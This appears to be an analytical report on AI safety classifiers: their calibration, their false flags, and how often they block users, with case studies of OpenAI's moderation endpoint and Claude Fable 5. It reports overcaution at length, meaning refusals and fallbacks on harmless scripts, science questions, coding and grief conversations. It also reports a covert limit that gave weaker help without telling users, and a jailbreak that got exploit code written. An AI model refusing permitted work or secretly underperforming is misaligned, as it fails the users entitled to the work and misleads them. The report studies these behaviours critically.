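Lee and colleagues had two human annotators label 200 answers from the end of training. Of the answers that Jev had confidently passed but the separate guard model had flagged, the annotators' final labels marked only 13.3% as harmful. The guard model had overstated the missed harm seven- to ninefold, so the true level after training was probably below 0.54%. But the audit also found 10 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, and two of the strongest available language models each caught at most one of them.

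The annotators also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They never both called one of Jev's confident passes harmful. The remaining errors seem to be in cases where the policy is unclear, and improving the reward or changing the judge can't resolve those until someone decides what the policy should say.

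## Whether the generator or the classifier is at fault

Retraining the generator makes sense only if most flags are correct. If most are false, the operator would do better to fix the classifier. For any one product, counting the correct and false flags would therefore settle much of the dispute between the three camps. Published studies rarely report that count, but they do show that a classifier's reliability depends on which generator produced the output, and they explain where false flags come from.

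### One classifier, many generators

A classifier's score should mean the same thing whichever model wrote the answer. If 90% of the verdicts that a classifier gives with 90% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other level, the classifier is well calibrated. The usual measure of how far it falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ labelled answers into $M$ bins by the classifier's confidence in its own verdict, then compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

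$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of verdicts in that bin that are correct, and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident about 60 answers and right on 80% of them, and 65% confident about another 40 and right on 60% of those. Its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$.

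*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models. One experiment grouped answers to jailbreak prompts by which of ten generators had written them. The table shows results for three of the guards.

| Guard model | Lowest ECE (generator) | Highest ECE (generator) |
|---|---|---|
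| Llama Guard | 10.5% (Llama 2) | 49.4% (Solar) |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive version | 22.2% (Solar) | 40.8% (Llama 2) |
| WildGuard | 9.2% (Qwen) | 37.3% (Koala) |

Llama Guard did best on Llama 2 and worst on Solar, and Aegis-Guard did the reverse, so neither generator is harder to judge for every classifier. Liu and colleagues suspect that the training data explains the difference. Llama Guard was trained on answers from Meta's Llama models and Aegis-Guard on answers from Mistral. WildGuard was trained on a wider mix and was better calibrated on average, but its calibration error was still four times as large on one generator as on another.

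The models are old and the samples are small, with 33 to 69 answers per generator. An accuracy measured on 45 answers has a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points, so the extremes probably reflect a real difference, but much of the ranking in between could be chance. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good verdicts. Llama Guard had its lowest ECE on Llama 2's answers, but also its lowest F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall), at 44.4%. And ECE doesn't show whether a classifier flags too much or too little. The study therefore can't show whether the generator or the classifier is at fault for any particular flag, but it's a good reason not to reuse one generator's threshold for another.

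Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides the classifier's logits by a constant to make its scores less extreme. On these jailbreak answers, it reduced the average ECE only from 20.3% to 17.1%. It also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so if a harmless answer scores higher than a harmful one, there is still no threshold that separates them correctly.

#### Later tests

Newer guards can also change their verdict on an unchanged answer. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), eight language models answered about 6,800 harmful questions with the help of Wikipedia passages. Five guard models then judged each answer twice, once with the passages in view and once without. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average. Of the eight models' answers, Gemma 7B's led to the fewest changed verdicts from Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, but the most from GPT-oss-20B.

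*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety classifiers with human labels on four generators' answers to harmful requests. When the requests were plain and half the answers were harmful, one widely used classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of Gemma 27B's, compared with 50% for guessing. This classifier would do better on ordinary traffic, because the researchers labelled only answers that another classifier had already flagged, which left out the obviously safe ones.

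A different design can help. Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, which hides some of the words in an answer and tries to restore them, first on the assumption that the answer is safe and then on the assumption that it is unsafe. Its score is the difference in how well the two assumptions explain the text:

$$s = \log p(\text{answer}\mid \text{prompt, unsafe}) - \log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt, safe}).$$

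A positive score produces a flag. Every hidden word contributes to the score, so a single alarming phrase has less influence than it does on a guard that predicts only a verdict. Across seven test sets held out of LLaDA-Guard's training, its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.8%, compared with 10.9% for WildGuard and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard model. But its ECE varied from 1.9% on one set of answers to 14.2% on another, written by Alpaca-7B. The sets also differ in their prompts and labelling rules, so the generator may not be the main reason for the variation.

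An operator can't rely on a guard's reputation for strictness either. In Lek and colleagues' tests, the largest ShieldGemma model looked far too lenient. It was right on 98% of harmless but alarming prompts, but its low F1 on Alpaca's answers implies that it missed most of the harmful ones. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the decoding method of the same name, tested 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and final answers from reasoning models. In its tests, the ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. Differences in settings may explain some of this disagreement, but an operator would face the same uncertainty.

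### The television audit

Some of the evidence on false flags comes from fiction. *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) examines whether OpenAI's models could write popular television without triggering OpenAI's own moderation endpoint, a classifier that developers can call separately.

They collected synopses of all 1,392 first-season episodes of 100 popular shows in the United States, up to three per episode, ranging from a single sentence to a scene-by-scene account. They replaced the names of characters and actors so that the models wouldn't just recall the episode. GPT-3.5 wrote two scripts for each synopsis and GPT-4 wrote one, almost 10,000 in all. The researchers ran each script through the endpoint 20 times because the same text didn't always get the same score. They also tested 81 real scripts from the same shows.

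The endpoint flagged 18.6% of GPT-3.5's scripts, 17.2% of GPT-4's and 69.1% of the real ones. Among the real scripts, it flagged half of those rated TV-PG and 71% of those rated TV-14, although OpenAI's terms allowed anyone aged 13 or over to use ChatGPT. Violence was by far the most common reason for a flag.

For the GPT-3.5 scripts, the researchers estimated how much each genre label changed the chance of a flag, holding the age rating and the other labels constant. Drama added about 26 percentage points, animation 25, science fiction 23, horror 22 and crime 17, while mystery subtracted 8. Each step up in age rating added about 4 points. Animation ranked high because of harassment scores, which is less surprising because the list included *South Park* and *Rick and Morty*.

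The real scripts are a control. People wrote them and broadcasters aired them, so no generator caused those flags. If the policy permits what a network can show to a 14-year-old, most of these flags were false, and a generator trained to avoid them would have to stop writing crime drama.

The gap between real and generated scripts is harder to interpret. A real script averaged 11,728 words, while the researchers' chosen prompt produced about 576 in a pilot test, so a real script had some 20 times as much room for a violent scene. The endpoint also flagged scripts based on the short and medium synopses much more often than the synopses themselves. This could be drift, or it could simply result from turning "a detective investigates a murder" into scenes. With the longest synopses, GPT-4's scripts drew fewer flags than the prompts did. Mahomed and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 wasn't faithfully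 writing the episode it had been given, which can lower the flag rate if the story is milder than the one the user asked for.

Mahomed and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT would block much of mainstream television, and that general-purpose systems can't tell legitimate uses of violent or sexual material from harmful ones. They think people can draw that line better. They also object to moving the filter into the generator, because some GPT-4 outputs were refusals and OpenAI presented the fall in violations purely as an improvement. Comedians interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) had similar complaints about restrictions on sexual material, dark humour and offensive jokes. One argued that writers moderate themselves and won't use what they don't like.

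The audit doesn't quite support the claim about blocking. ChatGPT at the time removed some flagged answers and only attached a warning to others, and the endpoint's yes-or-no result doesn't distinguish between the two. The scripts also weren't labeled under OpenAI's policy, so the 69.1% figure measures how much the endpoint differs from broadcasting standards. OpenAI replaced the tested version within weeks, and early checks suggested major changes.

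### Three causes of false flags

#### Surface words

Some classifiers flag text for containing a particular word, whatever the sentence means. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) gives the example of a positive text that OpenAI's early filter for GPT-3 marked as unsafe, apparently because it contained the word "lesbian".

Lek and colleagues tested whether guard models wrongly flag harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text. One Granite Guardian model flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word, 5.3% with two and 10.6% with three. LLaDA-Guard flagged none. In another test, they revealed prompts a little at a time and tracked the models' scores. When the phrase "credit card details" appeared, several models' scores jumped almost at once from low to near the maximum, and moving the phrase within the sentence could change whether the prompt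 was flagged.

#### Missing context

A classifier may also lack the information that makes an answer acceptable. A description of self-harm could be part of a therapy session, a novel or a threat. For this reason, *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three moderation systems on real therapy sessions, and it warns that such systems may limit what an AI therapist can discuss. A streaming classifier has even less information because it judges unfinished text.

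Giving the classifier more context doesn't reliably solve this. She et al. manually examined 150 of the changed verdicts on answers to harmful questions and found that the added passages had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in 64% of them. The figure was 62% for 50 of the changed verdicts on answers to harmless questions. Instructing the classifiers to ignore the passages made their verdicts somewhat more stable but didn't remove the problem.

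The prompt can mislead a classifier too. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly rose for two guards that use separate instructions for judging prompts and answers. In an earlier test, Liu and colleagues replaced the answer with a blank space, which Llama Guard 3 gave a 63% chance of being safe after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one. A generator that declines a harmful request can therefore be flagged because of the request, and retraining it to decline more often wouldn't help.

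The missing context may be the operator's own policy, since a ready-made classifier applies the policy it learned in training. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a method that reads the classifier's internal state, estimates the chance that each verdict conflicts with the operator's policy, and reverses the verdicts most likely to be wrong. The method improved agreement with the policy for all three classifiers tested, on both datasets, without retraining the classifiers.

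#### A boundary set wide on purpose

Other false flags come from a safety margin. The operator sets the classifier to block answers that come close to breaking the policy, even if they don't break it, so that borderline errors and cleverly reworded requests are still blocked.

The size of a sensible margin depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is harmful, $C_m$ the cost of showing a harmful answer and $C_f$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

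$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If showing a harmful answer is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the operator should block anything that scores above 5%. With a well-calibrated classifier, at least 90% of the answers that score between 5% and 10% are harmless, and the operator knowingly blocks them all. With a classifier as badly calibrated as Llama Guard was on Solar's answers, an answer that scores 5% could have almost any chance of being harmful, so the operator wouldn't know what share of the blocked answers were harmless.

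*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) shows the trade-off for prompts. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model caught 98.6% of 1,100 high-risk medical questions but also blocked 7.4% of 1,000 ordinary clinical ones. OpenAI's moderation model caught 46.0% of the high-risk questions and blocked only 0.2% of the ordinary ones. If a hypothetical clinic received 100,000 questions and one in 1,000 was high-risk, Llama Guard would catch about 99 high-risk questions and falsely flag about 7,400 ordinary ones, while OpenAI's model would catch about 46 and falsely flag about 200. Which model is better depends on how much harm the additional 53 high-risk questions would cause if they weren't caught.

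An operator can also create a margin by defining the forbidden category broadly, as Anthropic did for biology before it updated that classifier. A more accurate classifier would allow a narrower margin. Training the generator to stay outside the margin is riskier, because it turns a temporary allowance for the classifier's errors into a lasting limit on what the generator will say.

### Telling the two faults apart

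The most direct test is to have people label a random sample of the deployed generator's outputs, both flagged and unflagged. They see each output with its prompt and the written policy, but not the classifier's decision, which might influence them. Each output then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the classifier flagged it and whether the annotators judged that it violated the policy.

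| | Breaks the policy | Allowed by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | The generator is at fault | The classifier is at fault |
| **Not flagged** | Both are at fault | Neither is at fault |

Flags are usually rare, so the operator should sample the two rows separately and weight the results. Let $f$ be the share of all answers that the classifier flags, $a$ the share of the flagged sample that breaks the policy, and $b$ the same share for the unflagged sample. The generator's violation rate and the classifier's recall are

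$$\pi = fa + (1-f)b, \qquad T = \frac{fa}{\pi}.$$

Suppose a product generates a million answers and the classifier flags 5,000. Annotators label 400 of the flagged answers and find that 120 (30%) break the policy. They also label 2,000 unflagged answers and find two violations (0.1%). About 1,500 of the flags are therefore correct and 3,500 are false. Retraining the generator to follow the policy perfectly would remove at most 30% of the flags, and most of the complaints would continue.

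A small flagged sample is enough to settle this, since the margin of error on the 30% is only about 4.5 percentage points. The unflagged sample is much less precise. Two violations in 2,000 scale up to an estimated 1,000 missed violations in the whole million, but the true number could plausibly be from about 120 to 3,600, which puts the classifier's recall between 30% and 93%. An operator who skips the unflagged sample can still learn whether the flags are correct, but not whether the generator breaks the policy more often than the flags suggest.

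Some answers won't fit the table. At least two people should label each one, and the operator should report their disagreements separately, because these may come from an unclear policy, which is neither model's fault. If the operator has set the classifier's boundary wider than the policy's, annotators should also judge each flag under the classifier's own instructions. A flag that is correct under those instructions but false under the policy results from the wider boundary, and retraining the classifier on more examples of the same instructions won't remove it.

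The sample also has to come from the current generator and classifier. Results for one generator may not hold for the next, and people's judgements can diverge from toxicity scores after a generator has been detoxified. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) warns that even small updates can silently break classifiers that read a model's internal representations. According to *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a drop in a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 80% goes unnoticed until someone supplies correct labels, which may take days or weeks. The paper proposes statistical alarms for changes in the classifier's scores. An operator can use these alarms to decide when to repeat the labelling, but not to determine which model is at fault.

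### Why public figures seldom settle it

Outsiders can't run this test on a commercial chatbot because they have no random sample of its conversations and the product hides the answers they would need to judge. The company has both, but the conversations are private, and labelling unflagged answers is expensive because nearly all of them are harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out unflagged answers for that reason, even with a budget for more than 6,000 labels.

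Security concerns can also prevent outside checks. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a commercial system for protecting AI agents and reports its errors on a benchmark of 2,000 messages. One configuration wrongly blocked 36 messages and wrongly approved 47, while another wrongly blocked 82 and wrongly approved 20. But the developers withhold the production system's exact instructions, citing security and proprietary details, so outsiders can't check how it would treat a different product's traffic.

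The figures companies publish are mostly flag rates, such as Anthropic's 0.05% of requests, which combine correct and false flags. *PGuard* (2026) is a rare exception that measures how often a classifier blocks real traffic known to be benign. Its versions blocked 2.3–2.8% of text responses on average, but no more than 0.18% of responses in conversations that included images. These are false positive rates, and the share of flags that are false also depends on how often the generator breaks the policy. If one text response in 1,000 broke the policy and the classifier caught every one, a false positive rate of 2.5% would make about 96% of its flags false. If one in ten did, about 18% would be false, and the case for retraining the generator would look much stronger.

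## How often users meet the failure

Published figures for how often a classifier interrupts users range from less than 0.05% of requests to 100% of tasks in one coding benchmark. Much of that range comes from differences in what the figures count and what users were working on, rather than from differences in classifier accuracy.

### Requests, sessions and tasks

A company can report the share of requests that its classifier flags, the share of sessions (whole conversations) with at least one flag, or the share of tasks that a flag interrupts. If every request has the same chance $f$ of a flag, and flags are independent, the share of $n$-request sessions with at least one flag is

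$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

| Requests flagged | Sessions of 5 requests | Sessions of 20 requests | Sessions of 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.38% | 1.9% | 7.3% | 32% |

The last column is relevant to AI agents, which may send a model a hundred requests to finish one task.

In practice, flags cluster by subject, so they aren't independent. Suppose each session has 20 requests, 1% of sessions are about chemistry, and the classifier flags 5% of the requests in those sessions and none elsewhere. The overall rate is 0.05% of requests, but 64% of chemistry sessions contain a flag.

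Flags also cluster within a conversation, because the classifier rereads the earlier messages with each new one, including whatever triggered the first flag. Anthropic warns developers that they will get more refusals if they continue without resetting the conversation. For a given rate of flagged requests, this clustering means that fewer people run into the problem, but they run into it repeatedly. If 0.05% of requests are flagged and sessions are 20 requests long, 0.2% of sessions are affected when each affected session contains five flags, compared with 1.0% when each contains one.

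When a system falls back to a weaker model after a block, the number of blocks can understate how often users are affected. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that after one fallback, the system can send later requests straight to the weaker model, because the first model "would predictably" block them too. The log might then record one block in a conversation where the user got ten answers from the weaker model.

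A flag rate includes both correct and false flags, so it sets only an upper limit on the false ones. A classifier that flags 0.05% of requests can't have wrongly flagged more than 5 in 10,000.

### The Constitutional Classifier figures

Anthropic's two papers on Constitutional Classifiers give several rates for real traffic. The four in this table are easy to confuse, but each measures something slightly different.

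| Figure | What it measures | Weapons covered | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74% | False positive rate of the improved 2025 system | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Claude.ai |
| 0.38 points | Increase in refusals over the unguarded model | Chemical only | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| 0.073% | Requests refused by the older design, as rebuilt for the second paper | All four | First week after deployment |
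| 0.050% | Requests flagged by the newer system | All four | One month of shadow deployment |

The 0.38% is an increase in the refusal rate, although Cunningham and colleagues later quoted it as the refusal rate itself. The increase excludes conversations that the generator would have refused anyway, so the classifiers may have flagged more than 0.38% of conversations.

The 0.38% is also a share of sampled conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of requests. If conversations averaged eight requests and flags were independent, flagging 0.05% of requests would affect about 0.4% of conversations, which is no improvement. That figure would be lower if flags clustered in the same conversations. The newer system also covered more kinds of weapon, so it probably did interrupt people less, but nobody can calculate how much less from these two numbers.

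A better comparison is between the flag rates of 1.74% and 0.073%, because both systems paired an input classifier with an output classifier and covered all four kinds of weapon. Much of the difference may come from the thresholds the developers chose, which may have mattered more than the later change of architecture. Sharma and colleagues allowed up to 5% false positives on single questions from WildChat, while Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

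The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scored real traffic without acting on it. It may therefore not reflect what people do after a block, such as rewording the question and triggering another flag.

### Claude Fable 5

The flag rate can change a great deal while the generator stays the same, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

#### The launch

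Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When they flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

The announcement doesn't give the number of requests in a session. If flags were independent, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.26% of requests with 20 requests per session, or about 1.0% with five. Both figures are well above the 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that model's classifiers covered only weapons.

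The average was almost useless for predicting how often some users would see a fallback. A biologist could expect one on most questions, while a novelist might never see one, because Anthropic had arranged for most biology and chemistry requests to fall back. It no longer trusted a narrow filter for bioweapons and didn't want to delay the release while it built a better one.

#### The hidden limits

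Under another safeguard, Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with some work on building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, which describes its safety tests. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers protested within hours. One critic, Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

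The small percentage was a weak defence. Users who don't know that a classifier has intervened can't report a mistake, so complaints couldn't have revealed how many interventions were false flags. Making the safeguard visible invites complaints, but also makes its errors easier to find.

#### Suspension and return

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

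Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. The launch figure of less than 5% of sessions was therefore out of date within a month.

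According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If that's right, the company accepted more false flags on ordinary programming to block something it considered low-risk. The tradeoff may still have been worthwhile, because the alternative might have been a longer suspension.

#### The biology rewrite

On August 6, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier on its own platforms. It had rewritten the list of forbidden and allowed content with advice from outside experts, described the harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The drop was mainly in everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result, and in clinical work. Requests about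 virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5.

The 85% reduction applies only to biology fallbacks. If biology had accounted for half of all fallbacks, the total would have fallen by about 43%, and if it had accounted for a tenth, by less than 9%.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. If it missed few of those the old one caught, then roughly 85% of the old biology fallbacks were unnecessary, because they were on content that Anthropic now allows. Those flags had little to do with the generator's behaviour, so training it to follow the policy more closely would not have removed them.

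#### Charges for blocked requests

Anthropic charges for some requests it blocks. As of September 2026, a request that a classifier stops before any output is free if it concerns cybersecurity, but not if it concerns biology, distillation or the development of advanced AI models. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a block at the end of a 100,000-token conversation could cost up to a dollar, and Anthropic charges separately for the fallback answer.

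Anthropic chose these categories because it considers false positives less of a problem there, but its two explanations differ. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes them as having the lowest false positive rates, while the guide for developers refers to "low volumes of false positives", and neither page gives a number. A classifier for a rare subject could produce very few false positives a day even if most of its flags were wrong.

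A toxicologist studying a drug's side effects may also run into blocks that Anthropic considers correct, because the classifier is supposed to catch toxicology.

Cybersecurity seems to remain the harder problem. Anthropic tells users on its help page to expect high fallback rates in this area, even though Fable 5 can assist with routine security tasks. The checks also cover files, search results and the model's memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. An agent that reads hundreds of web pages has many more chances to be flagged than someone who asks one question.

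Anthropic has since added such classifiers to several other models, and it adjusts them to each model's capabilities. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that cybersecurity fallbacks are less frequent on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Users who move to a more capable model may therefore see more blocks on the same harmless questions, because the operator has more reason to worry about what that model could do.

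### What evaluators found

Organisations that test AI models ran into the classifiers as soon as they tried Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes what several of them found in the days around the launch.

Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into an overall index, recorded a fallback on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. It counted the fallback answers from Opus 4.8 as Fable 5's own, and Fable 5 still ranked first with a combined score of 64.9.

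Another evaluator, Vals AI, gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

Given the gap between the two scores, Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered 37.6% of all the questions after a refusal. The classifiers therefore blocked at least that many, and probably about 40% if Opus got a few wrong. Because these are exam questions, nearly all the flagged content was probably harmless, and the broad launch rule also covered much of it.

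In Anthropic's own apps, automatic switching is on by default, so a student using them would get something like the performance behind the 93% score. A developer using the API without setting up a fallback gets only a refusal, so their results would be closer to the 56% score.

Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. But its overall index averages over many subjects, so counting refusals as failures lowered the model's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. When a classifier blocks almost everything in certain subjects, a test's flag rate depends mostly on what share of its questions are about those subjects. That probably explains more of the difference between 8% and 40% than any difference in the classifier's accuracy.

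On some benchmarks, the rate was much higher than 8%. The Batch's chart shows a fallback rate of 100% for ProgramBench, a coding benchmark. Evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted because they contain more requests that could be flagged. If flags were independent, a rate of 0.43% per request would interrupt 35% of tasks that take 100 requests each. Sometimes the classifier switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

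Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate on blocked tasks, where Opus took over, was 17.6%. The blocked tasks may also have been harder, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the switch. The reported overall pass rate was 22.0%, but weighting the two groups by 65% and 35% gives about 21%, so the evaluators may have used a different count for the overall rate.

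Benchmark makers choose difficult questions, many of them about science, so none of these percentages estimates how often ordinary users meet the failure. But they are useful to someone whose work resembles the test. They also apply only to the classifiers of June 2026, before Anthropic tightened one and loosened another.

### Complaints about other products

Complaints can show what kinds of failure occur, but not how common they are. People who had no trouble rarely write to a regulator, and an outsider usually can't check what a complainant typed.

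In *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’*, Novak (2026) published complaints about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had 873 complaints that mentioned Grok and released 153 of them. Many were about cancelling subscriptions or usage limits. Those about moderation describe quite different problems.

A subscriber in Minnesota who had paid for three months in advance said that Grok had begun blocking nearly every video request, and called it a "bait and switch". The subscriber retried several requests that had worked before, using the same starting image and prompts, and Grok blocked all of them. If the account is accurate, something in the product had changed, although the test doesn't show whether it was the classifier, the policy or the generator.

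A writer in New Jersey complained that Grok refused to write about a fictional kidnapping and lectured them about morality. The lecture suggests that the refusal came from the generator, in which case a more accurate output classifier wouldn't have helped. By contrast, a complainant in Texas wanted completely explicit deepfakes, which many policies would forbid.

One person also alleged drift, claiming that Grok had produced disturbing pictures without being asked, including images of a child being harmed and of the user naked. Loosening the classifier would have helped the writer only if the classifier had caused the refusals, and it would have made the problem of unrequested images worse. xAI would therefore learn very little about which way to move its threshold by adding up all the complaints about moderation.

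*Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes how Runway, the video company, responded to complaints of over-blocking by clarifying its policy. In November 2026 Runway stated that sword fights, gunfights and horror are acceptable in fiction, but it kept its limits on sexualised minors, non-consensual scenarios and graphic gore without context. One purpose was to bring the written rules closer to what the moderation system already allowed, which makes the product more predictable but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of blocks.

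Runway also began accepting reports of both wrongly blocked content and forbidden content that got through. Most reports will probably be about wrongly blocked content, such as a filmmaker's battle scene, because someone who wanted a forbidden video and received it has no reason to complain.

Software developers who build on Runway's models also risk having their accounts suspended if too many of their requests are moderated, according to Runway's *Content Moderation System*, which advises them to screen requests themselves if necessary. A cautious developer may then block a request before it reaches Runway. Runway's flag rate would fall, but the developer's customers would have requests refused just as often, or more often if the developer's filter is stricter.

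### What a block does to a person

A flag rate counts a blocked joke the same as a blocked request for help during a crisis. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied the more serious case, refusals in conversations about mental health. They surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used language models for support, then interviewed ten professionals and six users.

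The study counted soft refusals, in which the model changes the subject instead of plainly declining, as refusals. It doesn't separate blocks by a classifier from refusals by the generator, so its findings are about the effects of refusals in general. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal, but this isn't an estimate of how common refusals are, because people with memorable experiences were more likely to take part.

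Some refusals came from misunderstandings. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young, and the model replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He said the system no longer seemed to be on his side, and he began to worry about what would happen to the information he had shared. Another participant was asking about the ritual use of a prayer when the model said it couldn't break curses.

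Others reacted more to the sudden change of tone than to the reason for the refusal. A woman who had used ChatGPT while grieving for a parent said she felt ashamed when it told her that a topic was inappropriate. A man who thought of it as a friend became angry and sad. One professional, possibly a psychologist, commented on such cases and warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me."

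The grieving woman eventually preferred blunt refusals to soft ones, because she could at least recognise them and understand that something she had written had triggered the system. When the model mixed standard warnings into an otherwise friendly answer, she found it harder to tell what was happening. Her experience suggests that a generator trained to give partial answers will not always leave the user better off than a block would. It may help to tell the user which part of the answer is missing.

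A fallback might have a similar effect, since a different model takes over mid-conversation. Tang and colleagues didn't test this, and the notice Anthropic shows would at least explain the change. A competent answer from a weaker model is clearly better than none for a programming question, but the change of voice may itself upset someone who has spent weeks talking to one model about a death.

The professionals rated a set of example refusals more favourably than the users did, giving them an average of 4.07 against the users' 3.64 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) above the short-term ones (3.49). Opinions varied widely, and the examples came mostly from news reports and Reddit, where bad experiences are overrepresented. Several professionals thought that sending a person in crisis to a human was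 the safest choice, even if it felt like rejection.

One user was furious when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another participant avoided the US crisis line because she feared that calling it would bring the police to her door, and as a disabled person she found suggestions to take a walk outside upsetting. The same advice was useful to him but useless to her, and the classifier that triggered it could not have detected the difference unless they had mentioned it.

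Participants suggested that a model should ask what the person means before refusing, and describe a refusal as a limit of the system, not as the user's fault. These changes could reduce the harm of a false flag even if the classifier's accuracy stayed the same.

Some people accepted a refusal and others went elsewhere. One switched from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini, which couldn't go as deep as she wanted but gave her some guidance. People who leave send no more requests, so the operator's flag rate may fall because the people it blocked most often are gone.

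## Whether one refusal leads to more

Users who continue after a block often have their next request fail too. "Refusal cascade" is a convenient name for such a run of refusals, but it isn't an established research term, and it can describe three different things.

After a refusal, the flagged text may stay in the conversation, so the classifier scores it again with every new message. The generator may also imitate its earlier refusal, which is still in the conversation. Or the prompt may keep leading the generator to produce content that the classifier flags, so each retry fails for the same reason as the first attempt. In this last case, the earlier refusal doesn't make later ones more likely, although the conversation log looks much the same as in the other two.

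A user can check whether the conversation caused the refusal by sending the latest request on its own in a new chat. If the request goes through, something in the old conversation was probably blocking it.

### Flagged text that stays in the conversation

Bricken and colleagues warn that resending a refused request to the same model triggers the block again, because the refused content stays in the history. Anthropic now tells developers, a little more cautiously, that a second attempt "usually earns another refusal".

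A harmless follow-up can fail for the same reason. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was rejecting even simple messages from security researchers if something earlier in the session had looked like forbidden cybersecurity content. The researchers had to start again in a new session. At least one user also found that agents failed when they reached security-related material in the code they were working on. These accounts come from posts on X and GitHub, and nobody has counted how often this happens.

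Resending does sometimes work. According to a support reply in *Getting request violated model provider acceptance policy*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, Anthropic's filter had wrongly blocked a user's harmless request, and such blocks often disappear on the second try. This is to be expected when a score is close to the threshold, because the generator may word its next answer differently, or the score may vary slightly between runs, as Mahomed and colleagues saw with OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Resending is unlikely to help when a passage scores far above the threshold.

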